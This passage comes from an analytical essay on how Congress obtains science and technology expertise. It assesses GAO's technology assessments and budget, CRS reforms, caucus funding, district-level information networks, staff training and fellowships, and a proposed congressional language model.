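GAO has partly conceded the point. In 2019 Persons promised separate methods and standards for technology assessments, as well as staff who would work mainly on them. GAO published a design handbook for assessments in 2021, after a year of public comment, and set up the Polaris Council, a group of outside advisers on science and technology. These steps weaken the objection. So does the range of subjects, since an office that could only look backward would be unlikely to study brain-computer interfaces and fusion. Competition from audit work seems a more serious problem than the auditors' habits of mind. Audits produce savings that GAO can report to Congress, so a busy manager will find it easier to defend another audit than another technology assessment.

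The case for GAO rests on its permanence and the number of people who depend on it. Brown says GAO regularly works for the chairs or senior minority members of more than 90 percent of standing committees, and it claimed $62.7 billion in financial benefits for fiscal year 2025. OTA had no such protection in 1995. In *The Return of Science and Technology Assessment for Congress*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Persons and his colleagues attributed Congress's investment in STAA to a growing "bipartisan recognition" of the need.

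The cut that House appropriators approved in June 2025 tested that protection. Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025) reported that their subcommittee had voted for it 6–4, along party lines. Democrats called it retribution for GAO's finding that President Trump had illegally held back money Congress had appropriated. A letter to the full committee, published by the R Street Institute (2025), put the cut at $396.5 million. The dispute was over GAO's audits and legal decisions and had little to do with technology assessment, but STAA would have been in the same budget. Duffany concluded that Congress needs a separate OTA, but that office would depend on the same committee and have far fewer members to defend it.

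In the end Congress gave GAO $811.9 million for fiscal year 2026, the same amount as the year before. GAO, a large agency with clients in both parties, thus kept its whole budget thirty years after the small Office of Technology Assessment lost all its funding in 1995. This is only one comparison, between two very different Congresses, but it is the best evidence there is for GAO's supporters.

GAO had the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025, but its 2026 budget pays for only 3,353 because funding stayed flat while pay and prices rose. FedScoop reported that almost 200 people had left after the budget fight and that GAO's information technology group was "particularly hard" hit. Gene Dodaro was Comptroller General in April 2025, and by April 2026 Orice Williams Brown was GAO's acting head. She requested $860 million for fiscal year 2027, a 5.9 percent increase that would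 still require cutting the workforce to 3,210.

Brown promised more technology assessments, on subjects including hydrogen and water quality sensors. But she told the Senate that work required by law, about half of what GAO has under way, comes first. If the agency keeps shrinking, the studies STAA starts on its own will be the easiest to drop. Those studies are its best response to the criticism that it is reactive, but they are also the kind of work the House Appropriations chairman wanted to curtail.

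## The Congressional Research Service, universities and local experts

Kelly's 2012 report proposed more detailed remedies for CRS than for OTA or GAO. She wanted Congress to insist that CRS fill its senior specialist posts with subject experts who had no administrative duties. She also wanted CRS to publish its non-confidential reports and to drop the "stultifying routines" that governed analysts' contact with the press and the executive branch. Separately, she asked the House to let caucuses, which members form around shared interests, once again pool money and hire staff.

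### What became of the 2012 proposals

In July 2012, a Republican and a Democrat introduced a House resolution to make CRS reports public, and in 2018 Congress passed a law that did so. The collection is still incomplete, according to *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, published in the newsletter First Branch Forecast in June 2026. CRS has not digitized all its older reports, and congressional staff can find more of them on the open web than on CRS's internal site.

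There is little sign that the shortage of senior experts has eased. In December 2011 the Federation of American Scientists (2011) reported that CRS was losing two analysts of intelligence policy and would not replace them for the foreseeable future. Two jobs covering Asia would also stay empty because of the budget. An order from Congress to fill such posts would have achieved little without funding. More recently, an opinion piece in The Hill warned that on many subjects CRS had only one real expert, so a resignation could leave a gap for months.

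The problem Kelly described with outside contact dates back to a 2004 memorandum that required CRS staff to be neutral when they spoke in public. Some analysts thought this barred them from reaching conclusions. In 2006 an analyst accurately described one of his reports to a journalist, a committee chair objected, and the director apparently told the analyst to apologize or lose his job. In 2012 CRS withdrew a report on tax policy that some members disliked, then reissued it with the same conclusions in softer language. The agency's union was still describing self-censorship in 2019. Karen Donfried has been director since 2024, but in First Branch Forecast's view some of the old culture remains.

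The managers had some reason to be careful. The House majority that closed OTA also cut CRS's staff by more than 20 percent, and an agency that annoys a committee chair can lose funding the following year. Kelly wanted analysts to take more initiative, but she did not explain how CRS would withstand a backlash from Congress.

CRS has one great advantage over OTA and STAA in that ordinary members use it. In fiscal year 2024 it answered 75,000 requests from congressional offices, or about 140 per member, counting committees' requests. It also held 1,850 in-person consultations. These figures measure how busy CRS is, not whether its answers helped, but no other agency comes close to meeting Kelly's demand for expertise open to everyone.

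The House granted part of her request on caucuses in 2015. Eckman (2023), in *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*, explains that members can now assign their own staff to an "eligible" caucus and move the money for those employees into an account the caucus runs. To qualify, a caucus must have registered in the previous Congress, with shared employees from at least 30 members' offices, and must have at least three House employees working for it. Only 11 of the 408 registered caucuses qualified in 2021–22.

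These conditions favor large, established groups over a few members with a new interest. They also do not require a caucus to admit both parties or to share its research with outsiders, as the Democratic Study Group did. The House has therefore restored much of the funding method it abolished in 1995, but not the cross-party service Kelly admired. Her 2019 report discusses the 1995 ban but does not mention the rule that partly reversed it.

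### Information from the district

By then Kelly was more interested in what Congress could learn outside Washington. The share of congressional staff based outside the capital rose from 22.5 percent in 1972 to 47.3 percent in 2016. They worked in about 900 offices and had no modern system for passing on what they heard. In *Modernizing Congress*, Kelly proposed connecting them with "information intermediaries", trusted local bodies that could gather and vet knowledge for a member of Congress. She suggested public universities, community colleges, libraries, local governments, news outlets, technology workshops and groups that run public discussions.

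A member's office would first find out which of these bodies its district had. Staff would record what constituents told them in a form a computer could sort, beginning with the subjects of the member's committees and the most common requests for help. The intermediaries would bring experts and residents together, disclose conflicts of interest, remove polarizing language and answer urgent questions. District staff would then join the office's policy discussions instead of only handling constituents' problems.

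Kelly thinks public universities are especially suitable. Congress founded the land-grant universities in 1862 to spread useful knowledge, and they already work with the Agriculture Department to bring research to rural areas. House and Senate rules restrict the gifts that members and staff may accept, which can include free services. Kelly says these rules also let public institutions collaborate with Congress more easily than private ones can.

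Universities that are easier to reach still have interests of their own. Public universities compete for federal research money, and in 2012 Kelly suggested that Congress keep up relationships with institutions whose research it had supported. Kelly's disclosure rule would help, but a member would still need someone who could tell when a university was arguing for its own budget.

Kelly's clearest example of organized local advice comes from Representative Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican with a large rural district. Crawford set up advisory councils to match his committee assignments, with one for the Ozark region, one for rivers and shipping, and one for the economy of the Delta. He planned a fourth on opioids. This is a sensible way to divide the work, since members need to know much more about their own committees' subjects than about others. But Kelly does not say who sat on the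 councils, how Crawford chose them or what became of their advice. A council on shipping will attract people who make their living from it, so it could easily become another channel for lobbying.

### What Kelly's study can show

Kelly studied the House offices of Crawford, Seth Moulton in suburban Massachusetts and Jim Cooper in Nashville. She interviewed 18 district staff there and drew on more than 80 interviews with Capitol Hill staff since 2012. The interviews show how these offices gathered information, but Kelly did not measure whether that information affected legislation, and she had no comparison group. The three members had agreed to let her in, so they may have been more willing to experiment than most.

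Moulton's office came closest to a legislative result. Veterans told his staff that federal agencies sent them long letters with the important part buried inside, and Moulton introduced a bill requiring agencies to mark clearly what the recipient had to do. A technology assessment probably would not have found that problem, which the veterans could explain without scientific training.

Cooper's staff simply contacted local academics when they needed help, and one staffer could not remember a researcher ever holding back. This is encouraging for Kelly's idea, but it also suggests that an office in a university city can manage without much new institutional support. Rural offices probably need the help more and have fewer researchers nearby.

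Larger experiments provide some evidence. Noveck, in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, her December 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, described a project in which more than 600 volunteer scientists supplied questions and information for over 40 congressional hearings. In Brazil, citizens sent the Senate 69,000 questions for 440 hearings in 2024, and senators responded to about 90 percent of them. Madrid, by contrast, enacted only one of the more than 28,000 proposals its residents submitted over seven years.

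Noveck argues that the design of the request matters most. An open invitation to comment produces opinions, while asking people how a particular clause would affect their work is more likely to produce evidence. She was still asking the House to pilot two recommendations from its modernization committee, one on public feedback about bills and the other on evidence for committees. Her examples show that Congress could collect useful material from many people at once, but like Kelly's interviews, they do not show that the material changed a law.

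### Training staff and borrowing experts

In *Digitizing Democracy*, Kelly (2024) proposed a simpler role for universities. She urged colleges in every state to offer professional certificates for congressional staff. The modernization committee's recommendation 102 had led Congress to let members' offices pay for staff to earn them. Kelly interviewed congressional staff between July and October 2023 and found that they cared about the credential, its cost and the chance to learn alongside colleagues. Every interview also covered using AI to save time.

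A certificate course would help district staff more than most of the other remedies, because they could take it near home. It would also address the gap in staff knowledge and skills, which was the widest gap in the 2016 survey of senior staffers. But the course would teach staff to judge evidence about a bill without giving them that evidence, and their office would lose the benefit when they left for better-paid jobs.

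AI policy shows Congress's need for technical advice. In June 2026 two representatives released a nearly 270-page draft framework for advanced AI models. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation said staff came to him knowing only that their boss wanted to "do something on AI." He said technical talent was scarce in general and scarcest on the right. Company briefings fill part of the gap. Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 across all issues, including AI.

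Congressional staff also have limited experience with AI. In *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, McDaniel (2026) reported in September that Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the center of the debate over AI safety.

Fellowships bring in expertise faster than a new agency could. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff who already work in government. Critics object that such programs too often have links to the technology industry. This is a serious concern when a fellow may help write rules for the industry, though it applies to some programs more than others.

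Kevin Kosar, a former CRS analyst now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thinks the fellowships are broadly useful but asks why Congress does not hire the experts itself. Congress cannot match the salaries at AI companies, but Kosar says it only needs people who know much more than the average legislator, not the field's leading researchers. His argument is persuasive because an employee can build experience over many years and owes nothing to an outside sponsor. Fellowships are still better for an office that needs help this year.

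### The First Branch LLM

Kelly's most ambitious proposal is the "First Branch LLM", named after Congress's place in the Constitution. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. In *Could Congress Leverage AI to Help Restore Faith in US Democracy?*, Kelly (2024) imagined a public system that would draw on congressional records, expert work and what constituents tell their representatives.

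Her plan begins with the information members' offices receive every day. All offices handle problems with veterans' benefits, Social Security and federal grants, but each keeps its own records. Kelly would remove the names and pool the data so that every member could see, for example, that the same benefit form was causing trouble across the country.

A "sandbox" shared by lawmakers and the public would combine this material with the holdings of the Library of Congress and the federal depository libraries, which keep government documents in every state. It would include a Constituent Voice Archive, a kind of Congressional Record for the public. Civil society groups would help members hold local meetings and collect statements from people whose identities they had checked. Kelly also hopes a fuller record would help courts interpret laws now that the Supreme Court has told them to defer less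 to federal agencies.

Kelly acknowledges some of the obstacles. Much of the data consists of letters, notes and recordings that a computer cannot easily sort, and some records are still in boxes in the Capitol basement. The system would be expensive, and in 2024 Congress had an innovation fund of only $10 million, with too few people to run it. She could point to two small trials of the methods for collecting input. Georgetown had tested a way of gathering community views in New Hampshire, and the Popvox Foundation, a nonprofit, had worked with a House committee on collaborative editing of a bill.

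She says less about how the model would weigh its sources. A thousand similar complaints might come from a real fault in a program or from one well-organized campaign. If the model merged them with scientific studies in a single answer, a staffer could not tell which parts rested on research. The system would need to show the source of each statement, and someone would have to decide which sources to include. Removing names may also fail to protect people with unusual circumstances in a small district.

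The nearest official project is at CRS, but it is narrower and doesn't involve constituents' testimony. The Library of Congress asked in March 2026 for $5.4 million for an AI platform that would analyze legislative data for CRS and help organize the library's collections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). CRS had also tested AI on bill summaries, and Donfried told a House committee in June that less than 3 percent of the results met its standards. FedScoop reported that she wanted $1.6 million a year for specialist staff and a better model.

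That result depends on the tools CRS tried and the standards it set, so it does not prove that AI cannot summarize bills. But summarizing one bill is much easier than what Kelly's model would have to do. The records are not ready either, since Congress will need at least four more years to put all its committee reports online. Kelly's 2026 request for money for the House Clerk's data systems would pay for some of this groundwork, which would be useful even if nobody built the model.

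### From peer review to lived experience

The First Branch LLM rests on a broader idea of expertise than Kelly's original one. In 2012 she separated "sentiment", such as polls and petitions, from "substance", such as credible data reviewed by other researchers. She wrote that Congress needed expertise that met the traditional standards of peer review. In 2019 she defined expertise "broadly to include lived experience", and by 2024 she was treating citizens' experiences as part of the foundation for a new information system.

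The change was partial. The 2012 report already recommended that universities offer "peer reviewed and/or experience based information", and Kelly still wanted scientific work in her 2024 model. But her main worry in 2012 was that Congress could not filter the information it received, and lived experience is harder to filter because it has no established equivalent of peer review.

The broader definition works well for some questions. Someone who has applied for a disability benefit may know more about the form than the official who designed it. But that experience is little help in judging whether the program reduces poverty nationally, and local testimony could not have settled whether Reagan's missile defense plan would work. Noveck's method is a reasonable compromise because it involves asking people about things they are in a position to know and requesting evidence for their claims.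 Kelly's trusted intermediaries could do the same, but she gives them few rules for deciding what counts as good evidence.

### Could a network replace technology assessment?

The best argument for replacing OTA with a network is that OTA got most of its expertise from thousands of outsiders, many of them from the kinds of institution Kelly wants to use. A network could put such people in direct contact with every member's office, answer questions in days and include the district staff whom OTA barely reached. It would also be hard to abolish, since Congress could not close thousands of universities and libraries by cutting one line from a spending bill. AI can now sort and compare contributions that would once have overwhelmed a small staff.

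The opposing argument is that OTA did more than gather experts. It also tested what they said and took responsibility for a single account that both parties could use. Nobody has that job in Kelly's network. Each member could consult different experts and arrive in Washington with different facts, and members with a research university nearby would get better advice than those without one. The network might then worsen the knowledge asymmetry that Kelly set out to correct.

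The second argument is stronger, at least for national questions about complex technologies. Kelly seems to agree, since she signed the letter asking Congress to fund OTA and welcomed the new work at GAO the same year she proposed the network. Local experts are more useful for showing how a national policy would work in a particular place.

GAO's irrigation study suggests how federal and local expertise could complement each other. Crawford's advisers in Arkansas could not have obtained the federal data behind the study's model. But farmers and a nearby land-grant university could tell his staff whether the model's assumptions held in the Delta, and what a new conservation rule would cost there.
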